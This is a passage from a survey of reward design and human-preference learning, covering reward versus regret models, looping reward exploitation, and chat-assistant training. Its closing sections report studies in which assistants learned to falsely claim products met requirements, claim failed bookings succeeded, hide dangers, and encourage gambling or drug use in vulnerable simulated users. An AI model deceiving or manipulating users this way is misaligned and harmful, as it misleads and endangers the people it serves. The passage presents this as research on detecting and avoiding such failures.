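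The failure came from the participants' feedback. A simulated teacher eventually taught every type of learner the task by giving a high reward for reaching the goal and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. Real participants kept rewarding the steps along the way, even as learners exploited those rewards, and they didn't reduce the rewards any more for reward-maximising learners than for the others.

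This result seems to conflict with the maze study, where the ratio of reward to punishment fell as γ rose. But Ho and colleagues looked only at rewards for correct steps, whereas the maze ratio also included punishment for wrong ones. Teachers may keep praising every correct step but have more to punish when a robot goes in circles.

### Rewarding what has not happened yet

Some signals are not judgements of past actions, such as the rewards for unused bowls and trays in Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's simulated kitchen. COACH would credit them to the wrong actions, as TAMER does. Changing γ or λ would not help, since neither can assign credit to an action the robot has not taken.

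Thomaz and colleagues instead changed the interface to give teachers a separate way to direct the robot's attention. In a second user study, the robot's learning improved on several measures.

### Experts who write reward functions

People who train virtual dogs might grade single actions because they don't know how a learning algorithm uses reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts writing reward functions typically did the same. They weighed how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm would maximise the total reward, and the resulting reward functions often described the wrong task.

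Technical knowledge is therefore not enough to prevent the mistake. Judging whether an action looks good is much easier than checking the total reward of every route an agent could take.

### Counting the future twice

A teacher may judge behaviour "with a model of its long-term consequences in mind" (Li, Hung and colleagues, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, 2013). An agent that adds up the teacher's future signals then counts the same consequences repeatedly.

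Suppose the teacher rewards each move with its action value, and the robot walks straight to a door eleven moves away, where the real reward is 1. Her signal for the first move is γ¹⁰, because ten moves remain after it. Her signal for the second is γ⁹, which the robot discounts by γ to get γ¹⁰. Each of the eleven signals adds γ¹⁰ to the robot's return, so the total is 11γ¹⁰, eleven times the correct value.

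This would do no harm if it multiplied every route's value equally, but the robot collects more signals the longer it stays in the room. The table extends the earlier example to other kinds of signal. As before, the robot starts beside the door, the task ends at the door, and γ = 0.9.

| What the teacher's signal measures | Signals for going in, stepping away, stepping back | Return from going in | Return from back and forth |
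|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action value | 1, 0.81, 0.9 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Advantage | 0, −0.19, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage plus 0.5 | 0.5, 0.31, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Advantages still rank routes correctly when the robot adds them up, because each one subtracts the value of the current state. An advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the real reward for the step and s′ is the next state. When the robot adds these along a route, the value added for each state cancels the value subtracted at the next step. The sum is the route's true return minus the value of the starting state, and that value is the same for every route.

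The cancellation works only if every signal refers to the same V. When a teacher judges a learner against its current behaviour, V changes as the learner improves, so an agent that stores old signals mixes feedback based on different standards. General praise also prevents the cancellation, as the last row shows. The experiments with dogs suggest that people both judge against current behaviour and give general praise.

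At γ = 0, the robot beside the door goes in under all four descriptions, because going in has the highest immediate signal. Myopic learning is therefore a safe choice when the designer does not know which kind of judgement the teacher is making, although it fails when the teacher rewards only the goal.

The double-counting argument also assumes that the teacher looked far enough ahead. If she considers only three moves and the task depends on ten, a myopic agent will never learn about the other seven. A far-sighted agent might learn about them, but it would also count the next three moves more than once, so no discount factor corrects both problems.

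### Getting teachers to reward goals

Some teachers reward results. The TurtleBot's teacher used the reward of 4 for a completed approach, and one participant in the 2015 dog experiment gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser. The simulated teacher succeeded with every type of learner, which shows what people could gain from a similar strategy. Animal trainers' methods suggest that people can learn to give feedback differently, but only with deliberate instruction.

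The interface also affects how people teach. Li and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris. One version of the interface showed the agent's performance in past and current games, another showed how uncertain the agent was about its latest action, and a third showed neither. Both displays led people to train longer and give more feedback. Agents trained with the performance display played better than those trained without a display, but agents trained with the uncertainty display played worse, even though they received the most feedback.

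Li and colleagues explain this with the saying "you get what you measure", meaning that people try to improve whatever number they can see. Teachers who saw the performance display concentrated their feedback on a narrower range of board positions. The experiment did not test whether they had switched from judging placements to rewarding results. Even if they had, a myopic agent could not have made good use of the change.

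In the 540-person study, people saw their learners walk in circles but kept giving the rewards that caused it. In a stronger test, researchers would tell teachers in advance that the learner adds up all the reward they give, display the total reward around each loop, and compare the results at γ = 0 and γ near 1. If teachers then stopped rewarding progress, a designer could use a far-sighted agent without removing the end of the task.

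## Comparing two stretches of behaviour: is a preference about reward or about good decisions?

A teacher can watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour, called segments, and say which she prefers, instead of rating each action. From many such choices, the learning algorithm infers a function that scores single actions, using a preference model, which is an assumption about how she chooses. The preference model determines whether the scores are rewards, which an agent should add up, or judgements that already take the future into account.

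### Two formulas and a delivery van

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* and most later work assume that people choose by partial return, R, the total reward within a segment:

P(first preferred) = logistic(R₁ − R₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed in 2022 that people choose by regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. If V* and Q* are the state and action values under the best policy, then

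regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a)

P(first preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

A segment with no mistakes has a regret of 0. When every action has a predictable result and γ = 1, the values of the states in between cancel, leaving

regret = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move gives a reward of −1, or 0 if it lands on a square with a coin, except the final move, which gives 50. The best total from the start is therefore 45. One segment shows the van driving three moves away from the destination, with coins on the first and third squares. The other shows it driving three moves towards the destination, with no coins.

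| | Away, over two coins | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the segment | −1 | −3 |
| Best total still available at the end | 43 | 48 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without the coins, both segments would have a partial return of −3, and a teacher who chose by partial return would have no preference between them. The same problem arises in chess, where a clip from the middle of a game contains no reward.

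The models also score lucky outcomes differently. A segment in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret if buying the ticket was a bad bet.

### What 50 people chose

To compare the models, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them drive a van around a ten-by-ten grid with brick roads, roadblocks, and sheep. Hitting a sheep ended the trip with a reward of −50. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

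Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate partial return and regret for every segment. They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well.

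People's preferences also depended on where a segment started and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, they tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). The participants knew the rewards and could see the map, which made prospects easier to judge than they would be in an unfamiliar task. But the researchers had designed the grid so that bad driving was obvious and the best route was hard to find.

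The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch it did worse than driving at random.

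Choices based on regret can also contain information that choices based on partial return lack. Suppose a gamble pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability, and refusing it pays 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A teacher who always picks the segment with more reward ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A teacher who chooses by regret prefers gambling to refusing when the prize is 11, even in the segment where the gamble lost, and prefers refusing when the prize is 9.

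### Learning advantage and calling it reward

Both preference models add up a score for each step, so an algorithm can fit either with the same formula:

P(first preferred) = logistic(Σ₁ g(s,a) − Σ₂ g(s,a))

The function g approximates the teacher's reward if she chooses by partial return, and the optimal advantage A* if she chooses by regret. Which one the algorithm has learned cannot be determined from the choices alone, because a teacher who chose by partial return and whose rewards equalled those advantages would make the same choices.

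In a 2024 AAAI paper on advantage and reward, Knox and colleagues examined what happens when people choose by regret but the designer assumes they choose by partial return. In the van example, g would be −1 for each of the three moves away from the destination and 0 for each move towards it. The van only needs to take the highest-scoring move on each square. TAMER uses the same greedy rule, which is correct here because advantages already include later rewards.

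A designer who thinks g is a reward will instead have the agent add up future scores. Knox and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same if the scores are exact advantages, but the agent uses computation or practice for planning it does not need.

In simulations on 100 grids, Q-learning still needed less practice when it misused learned advantages in this way than when it used the true rewards, because each advantage immediately showed whether a move was a mistake. This may help explain why algorithms that assume partial return have worked well even though the assumption describes people poorly.

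### Loops and early endings

A learned g is never exact. Comparisons between segments of equal length, like those in the Atari experiments, also cannot determine a constant added to every score. The constant doesn't affect a greedy agent, because it shifts every action's score equally, but an agent that adds up scores over time can fail badly.

On plain road, a move away from the destination has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one move out and one back, and a move towards it has an advantage of 0. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high. Driving away then earns −0.5 and driving back earns 1.5, so each round trip earns 1. At γ = 1, the van will repeat the trip forever. If the scores are all too low, every loop has a negative total and the agent tries to end the task as soon as it can, which would be wrong for a robot that is supposed to keep patrolling a building.

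Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, with simulated teachers who chose by regret. The best policy ended the task in some grids and continued forever in others. The greedy and summing agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better agent from the sign of the highest-scoring loop. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

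The summing agent did not always perform worse. If the best policy is to continue forever, a mistaken preference for loops can offset other errors in g. But the designer cannot rely on this, because nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total in a learned g.

One partial remedy is to let segments run past the end of the task and fix the score of every later step at 0. Suppose a three-step segment reaches the destination on its first step. Adding a constant c to g raises its total by c but raises the total of an unfinished three-step segment by 3c, so comparisons between the two contain information about c. In the simulations, this remedy moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

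A designer could also subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people actually chose by partial return.

### Language models: each reply at γ = 0

To train a chat assistant on preferences, developers show people a conversation and two possible replies and ask which they prefer. The conversation is the state, each reply is an action, and each segment is one step long. Developers fit a reward model to the choices and train the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and other assistants treated each reply as a separate problem, even though conversations continue. They trained the assistant to maximize the score of each reply without counting the scores of later replies, so in effect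 γ = 0.

If the scores are rewards, maximising only the immediate one is hard to justify. Suppose one reply is worth 0.6 to the user now and leads to later replies worth 0.2, while another is worth 0.3 now and leads to later replies worth 0.9 (invented figures, without discounting). An assistant that maximises immediate reward picks the first, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1.2. The preference data also give no basis for choosing the discount factor γ, because a one-step segment contains no later reward to discount.

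If people choose by regret, the scores are advantages. The first reply then has an advantage of −0.4 and the second has 0, so an assistant that looks only at the current score picks the second. The training code is the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues argue that the regret interpretation is more consistent because it does not assume that the developers ignored the future.

The interpretation depends on what people consider when they compare replies. The preferences that support the regret model came from people who could see the destination on a grid. A person reading two replies may have little idea how the conversation would continue, so her choice might reflect only the replies themselves. If so, the assistant would be myopic in effect as well as in its training.

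Advantages are also harder to reuse than rewards. If a road closes, a van that acts greedily on advantages learned on the old map will keep heading for it, just as the myopic robot kept driving into the cabinet.

Researchers have since built methods that start from regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) builds on a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety in the agent's actions. In that setting, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The algorithm can therefore replace g with log π(a|s) and fit the policy π directly to people's choices, without a reward function or a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

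*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, arguing that people judge a reply against alternatives they imagine. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls both partial return and regret "mainstream preference models".

### What the teacher has to know

A teacher who chooses by partial return needs only to see the segment and have a sense of how much reward each event is worth. The two coins and the penalty for each move are visible. A teacher who chooses by regret also has to judge how well the van could have done from the start of the segment and how well it could still do from the end. This may take no conscious effort in a familiar grid, but in chess she would have to know the best continuation from both positions.

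*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the reward and regret models that requires less of the teacher than the regret model does. It suggests that people can learn enough from watching the segments to extrapolate a little beyond them.

A teacher may also be wrong about the world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a teacher who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a segment in which it heads left. If the learner has a correct map and assumes that she chooses by regret, it will conclude that she values something at the left edge.

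Marklund and Van Roy instead score each segment by its bootstrapped return, the reward within the segment plus the teacher's own estimate of what will follow:

Σ r(s,a) + V(end)

The learner fits the reward r and the estimate V separately, so the teacher's mistake about the left edge goes into V, and r still describes what the teacher wants. Under stated assumptions about how preferences fit together, the resulting r provably leads to the right goals even when the teacher's beliefs are wrong. The method also recovers a suitable reward function from a teacher who chooses by partial return, because V can be 0.

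An agent that learns r this way has to be far-sighted, because r leaves out the future and a greedy agent would do badly with it alone. The agent has to plan with its own map, which is more accurate than the teacher's. This lets it correct her mistakes about how the world works, whereas a greedy agent trained on her advantages will copy them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. Marklund and Van Roy use chess to illustrate the mistake in the title. People may often prefer segments in which the opponent's queen is captured, but only because the capture helps win the game. An algorithm that assumes partial return could learn to value captures for their own sake.

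### Judging an agent that will make mistakes

Even a teacher who knows the task perfectly can mislead the agent, because regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the segment ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long route away from it. A perfect driver should take the short route. But if the teacher prefers that route and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

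They propose replacing the optimal advantage A* in the regret formula with the advantage under the policy that the teacher believes the agent will follow. Ideally, she would imagine the best policy that training on those segments could produce. That policy would drive perfectly if the preferences were unlimited and error-free and the agent could learn any policy, but it may drive much worse if data is limited.

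In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues significantly changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities. In separate simulations, teachers who assumed the agent would behave perfectly often produced worse agents. The human result fits the dog-training experiments behind COACH, in which people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had walked before. It also makes the language-model interpretation less certain, because a person who expects poor replies later in a conversation may judge the current one differently.

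Another objection, from *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), is that learning by regret treats all the behaviour in the segments as if the best policy had produced it, although most of it comes from worse policies. The paper defines regret as the gap between the best policy's expected return and the return of the policy that produced the segment, so the learner has to know which policy that was.

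### Training teachers to follow one model

A designer can try to change how people choose instead of looking for a preference model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the rewards and, except in a control group, tried to move their choices towards partial return or regret.

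| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the partial return or regret of each segment | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it with the van, then tested in another task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

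Showing people the numbers would not work in practice, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Teaching could work, at least when people judge the task they trained on. In the other task, where a spaceship had to reach Earth, people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people trained on partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them, and suggest teaching people to estimate it by intuition.

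The control group in the spaceship task, which was trained in neither model, may be the most informative. The regret model fitted its choices better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained on partial return. This is further evidence that people naturally consider where a segment leads, although it again comes from a small grid with known rewards.

The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the grid with tunnels that led to random places, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this last question to make people consider the van's luck as well as its decisions, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret, which ignores luck. A designer who rewords a question therefore has to test how people interpret it.

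Each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated every choice as independent. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values are probably too low.

Choices that fit a preference model better did not always produce a better agent. People taught to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group did, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. Teaching people to use regret in the same task improved both how well their choices fit the model and the reward functions learned from them.

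These results are more encouraging than those of Ho and colleagues, whose 540 participants kept rewarding steps that led their learners in circles. Those participants had to discover from the learner's behaviour that their feedback was causing the problem, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues told people directly what to judge. A designer could ask people about decisions if the agent will be greedy, and about outcomes if it will be far-sighted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of preference, since preferences about outcomes can establish that winning a lottery is better than losing, and preferences about decisions can establish that buying the ticket was a mistake.

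## Chat assistants: rating the next reply or where the conversation leads

To judge where a chat assistant's reply leads, the teacher has to guess what the user will say next and how the assistant will respond. When developers train an assistant one reply at a time, with γ = 0 between turns, it can learn about later turns only through the teacher's guess.

### A question that looks worse than an answer

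Suppose a user asks when Mother's Day is. The date differs between the United States and Britain, and the assistant doesn't know where the user lives. It can give the American date immediately or ask which country the user means. In this example, half the people who send this message are American and half are British. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| First reply | Rating of the reply alone | American user, after the exchange | British user, after the exchange | Average after the exchange |
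|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the American date | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Asks which country | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A teacher who sees only the first reply prefers the date to the question, because the date looks complete and the question contains no information. If she follows both exchanges to the end, she prefers the question, because it keeps the British user from getting a wrong date, even though the American user has to send an extra message.

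The assistant should give the American date without asking if more than about 86 per cent of users are American. If their share is p, giving the date earns 9p + 2(1 − p) on average, or 2 + 7p, which exceeds the 8 earned by asking when p is above 6/7. A single teacher cannot discover this from her own case, because if she is American, she will rate the date 9 and never find out that it misled other users.

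Raising γ and adding up the ratings of single replies would create another problem. Suppose each question earns 4 and the correct date, given after a question, earns 7. Asking once and then answering is worth 4 + 7γ, which beats an immediate answer when γ exceeds 0.43. At γ = 0.9, this is worth 10.3, but asking questions forever is worth 40. As with the positive circuit in the maze, the assistant earns more by never finishing, unless teachers quickly lose patience with repeated questions. A designer can avoid this problem by scoring the exchange as a whole.

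### Did the question lead to the right answer?

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that assistants seldom asked about ambiguous requests because their replies were rated one at a time. They used real Google searches for which several people had each marked an answer. Different answers often meant that people had understood the question differently, so each distinct answer was given a simulated user who wanted it.

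For each search, the assistant produced several clarifying questions and one direct answer. A language model that knew what the simulated user wanted replied to each clarifying question, and the assistant then gave its answer. Each first reply, whether a question or a direct answer, was scored by the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they wanted. In the Mother's Day example, giving the date would score 0.5 and asking the question would score 1. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer was preferred, to discourage needless questions. Training made the higher-scoring replies more probable.

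People supplied the answers that defined success, but a simulator generated the later turns. GPT-4 replaced that simulator as the user in the final tests, so the assistant could not succeed just by adapting to the simulator's habits.

The table gives results on 1,960 test questions. The measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers it found.

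| Training for the first reply | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Gemma (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same examples, then a model of single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same examples, then success after simulated turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on look-ahead scores beat training on single-reply ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points, but some of that gain may come from the look-ahead scores using the correct answers to these searches. The single-reply ratings came from an existing reward model trained on general conversations. A cleaner comparison would have the same people judge the same clarifying questions with and without the later turns.

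Clarifying questions also helped on unambiguous searches, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user already knew the answer, so its replies could have narrowed the possibilities, even though a reply that contained the answer counted as a failure. A person who needed the answer might be unable to give that help.

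The assistants learned what to ask better than when to ask. One version of Llama 2 could choose whether to ask a question before answering. It answered 44 per cent of searches directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 if it had picked the same share at random. Its choices agreed with people's labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent by chance. It was somewhat better at recognising searches that it could answer correctly without asking (61.9 per cent, against 55.4 per cent by chance).

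### Simulating the next two turns

A short factual search has a correct answer to check. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied a similar idea to longer work, in which a user and an assistant write a document, program or solve a mathematics problem together. The reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that might follow from it:

reward(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future)

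The score R rises with the quality of the final result and with a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and it falls as the conversation gets longer. GPT-4o-mini was given the user's goal and played the user, so no person took part in the training. It simulated up to two further turns, three times for each reply. The optimisation horizon was therefore two turns past the current reply.

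One exchange from the programming task resembles the Mother's Day example. The user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a finished function, but it also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not ask for. Reply B first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored 0 on a test of the code, because A was wrong and B contained no code. When Wu and colleagues simulated two or three further turns, B scored much higher, because the answers to its questions led to a correct program.

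They compared the trained model with the same Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) under written instructions to ask questions.

| Measure | Instructed to ask | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (0–100) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed the tests (%) | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics problems solved (%) | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, documents (0–100) | 62 | 92 |
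| Interactivity, programming (0–100) | 33.7 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics (0–100) | 46 | 60 |

The paper's headline figure of 18.5 per cent better task performance is the average relative gain in the first three rows. In absolute terms the gains were two to four points, and the assistant still failed most problems. The gains in interactivity were much larger, but interactivity was part of the training reward. The best evidence for looking ahead comes from a separate comparison on the document task, where models trained with one to three simulated turns did better than models trained on any of three immediate rewards. One of those immediate rewards differed from R only in leaving out the future turns.

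In the user study, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with the original Llama model, the version with instructions, or CollabLLM. Real people supplied the later turns, at least eight per conversation. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner. As the conversation went on, ratings fell for the original model and rose for CollabLLM. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

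The participants liked an assistant trained to look ahead, but the study cannot isolate the effect of the longer horizon because none of the three assistants received the same training with an immediate reward. Participants also gave their ratings at the end of the session, before anyone had put the document to use.

CollabLLM's training increased clarifying questions, even in cases that needed none. On a separate set of questions about short passages, the version trained on programming responded with a clarifying question in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent for the original model, and in 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

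### Comparing finished conversations

Another option is to judge the conversation only after it ends. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had a judge compare two complete conversations with the same starting point. The judge doesn't rate individual replies, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each one contributed.

It does this with a second network, which estimates at every turn how likely the judge is to prefer the finished conversation to a rival one. A reply gets credit for raising that estimate. In an invented example, a clarifying question that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.65 has an advantage of 0.15. The final preference counts at every turn without discounting.

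Models simulated every human role, although the paper's title refers to human feedback. The assistant played a tutor explaining a topic to a student, who might learn best from discussion, lectures or practical work. A second model played the student, and Google's Gemini Ultra judged which lesson was better. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their goal in this setting was to match Gemini's preferences, not a person's.

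They trained tutors with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. When the algorithm learned a reward from preferences between whole conversations, Gemini chose the resulting tutor's lessons over those of a tutor trained on single replies 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 82 per cent with the larger. A second algorithm learned no reward and searched directly for a tutor whose lessons Gemini would choose over any other tutor's. Its tutor won 72 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 93 or 95 per cent with the larger (two entries in the results disagree).

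In an intermediate method, the judge compared two replies to the same message after seeing how each conversation ended. The tutor trained this way did no better than one whose judge had only estimated each reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, winning 48.5 per cent of comparisons between the two. The tutor that learned from whole conversations beat each of them about 60 per cent of the time.

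Showing the judge how each conversation ended was therefore not enough. Shani and colleagues suggest that the endings went out of date because they showed how the tutor would have acted before training changed it. A clarifying question has little value until the assistant learns to make good use of the reply. Dandekar and colleagues' example of a driver near a cliff edge raises the same difficulty, because the best decision now depends on how well the agent will act later. Comparing two replies at one point in a conversation also doesn't test whether the conversation should have reached that point.

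In the paper's other experiment, a simulated car dealer learned to sell at the highest price. The researchers note that an opening demand that looks bad by itself can be part of a good strategy, though here the strategy serves the dealer's goal. Training on whole conversations makes an assistant better at steering a person toward whatever outcome the judge's criterion favors.

### Ratings that reward false assurances

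Even the end of a conversation can be too early to rate it if the user then acts on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied assistants that advise shoppers, who then decide what to buy. A rating given then is still foresight feedback, because the shopper has not yet used the product. It depends on her beliefs about the product, which the assistant has just influenced.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant tells the truth, she buys nothing. If it claims that one model has 8K, and she is 90 per cent sure that this is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. (The 90 per cent is invented.)

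| What the assistant tells her | Expected value when she rates the conversation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | 0 | 0 |
| This one has 8K | 0.8 | −1 |

When a customer rates a reply on what she expects to happen, the rating favours a lie over the truth, and rating it on the outcome reverses that preference. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

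Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and picks one of three products or none. A language model acting as a world model then predicts the outcome, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement. The judge uses both the conversation and this outcome to decide which of two interactions was better. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was both judge and world model, so no person gave feedback during training.

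The world model must not rely on the assistant's claims. If it did, the assistant could earn a good simulated outcome by saying the television had 8K. The paper suggests leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The shopper's decision may still depend on what the assistant said, as it would in reality, but the result of that decision should not.

The next table shows the results for a Llama 2 assistant with 7 billion parameters. Utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough gives 0.67.

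| When the judge gave feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When feedback came before the outcome, satisfaction was nearly perfect, although shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Feedback given after a simulated outcome made utility positive, even when the weaker world model ran the simulation. That is encouraging for designers who lack a much stronger model to simulate outcomes, but the prediction here was easy because it only involved checking a product against one stated requirement.

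Training on shopping also changed scores on unrelated tests. On a benchmark that checks whether models make things up, a Llama 3 assistant's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

The human study is the strongest evidence. Two hundred people recruited online each received a shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They chose what to ask the assistant, saw replies it had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

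| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one was much more likely to mislead them. A company that collected ratings only at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. After people learned the outcome, the difference in ratings was far too large to attribute to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸, with about 100 people per assistant). The first rating was significantly correlated with utility for the honest assistant but not for the other (p = 0.47).

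The task suited hindsight well because the requirement was explicit, the truth could be revealed within moments, and nobody had spent their own money. By contrast, advice about a career or a medical decision can take years to prove wrong, and the person may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

### Assistants that learned to manipulate simulated users

Asking users whether they are satisfied seems a natural way to find out where a conversation led. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users approve of things that harm them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant on ratings from simulated users in four settings.

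| Setting | Assistant replies per conversation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | 1 | To encourage habits such as gambling or drug use |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views |
| Booking a trip or table when the booking system fails | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers, so that the user goes ahead |

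The training therefore rewarded single replies in two settings and very short conversations in the other two. In the conversations, simulated users rated every reply from 1 to 10, and their ratings were combined into one score. (One appendix describes a sum and another an average, which can differ because some users left early.) The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations became positive examples, and the lowest-scoring sixteenth became negative ones. Every reply in a chosen conversation received the same label, so a first reply could get credit for a later good rating.

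Manipulation did not need a long horizon. The assistant was almost entirely harmless at first, except in some of the risky-action cases, but it began to behave harmfully after a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, though their experiments could not test this.

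A second turn did help the assistant tell users apart. In one experiment, half the users were vulnerable, but the opening messages gave few clues about which ones. The assistant struggled to distinguish them when it had one reply but had no trouble when it had two. In another experiment, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant had to learn about each user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20 per cent of the others.

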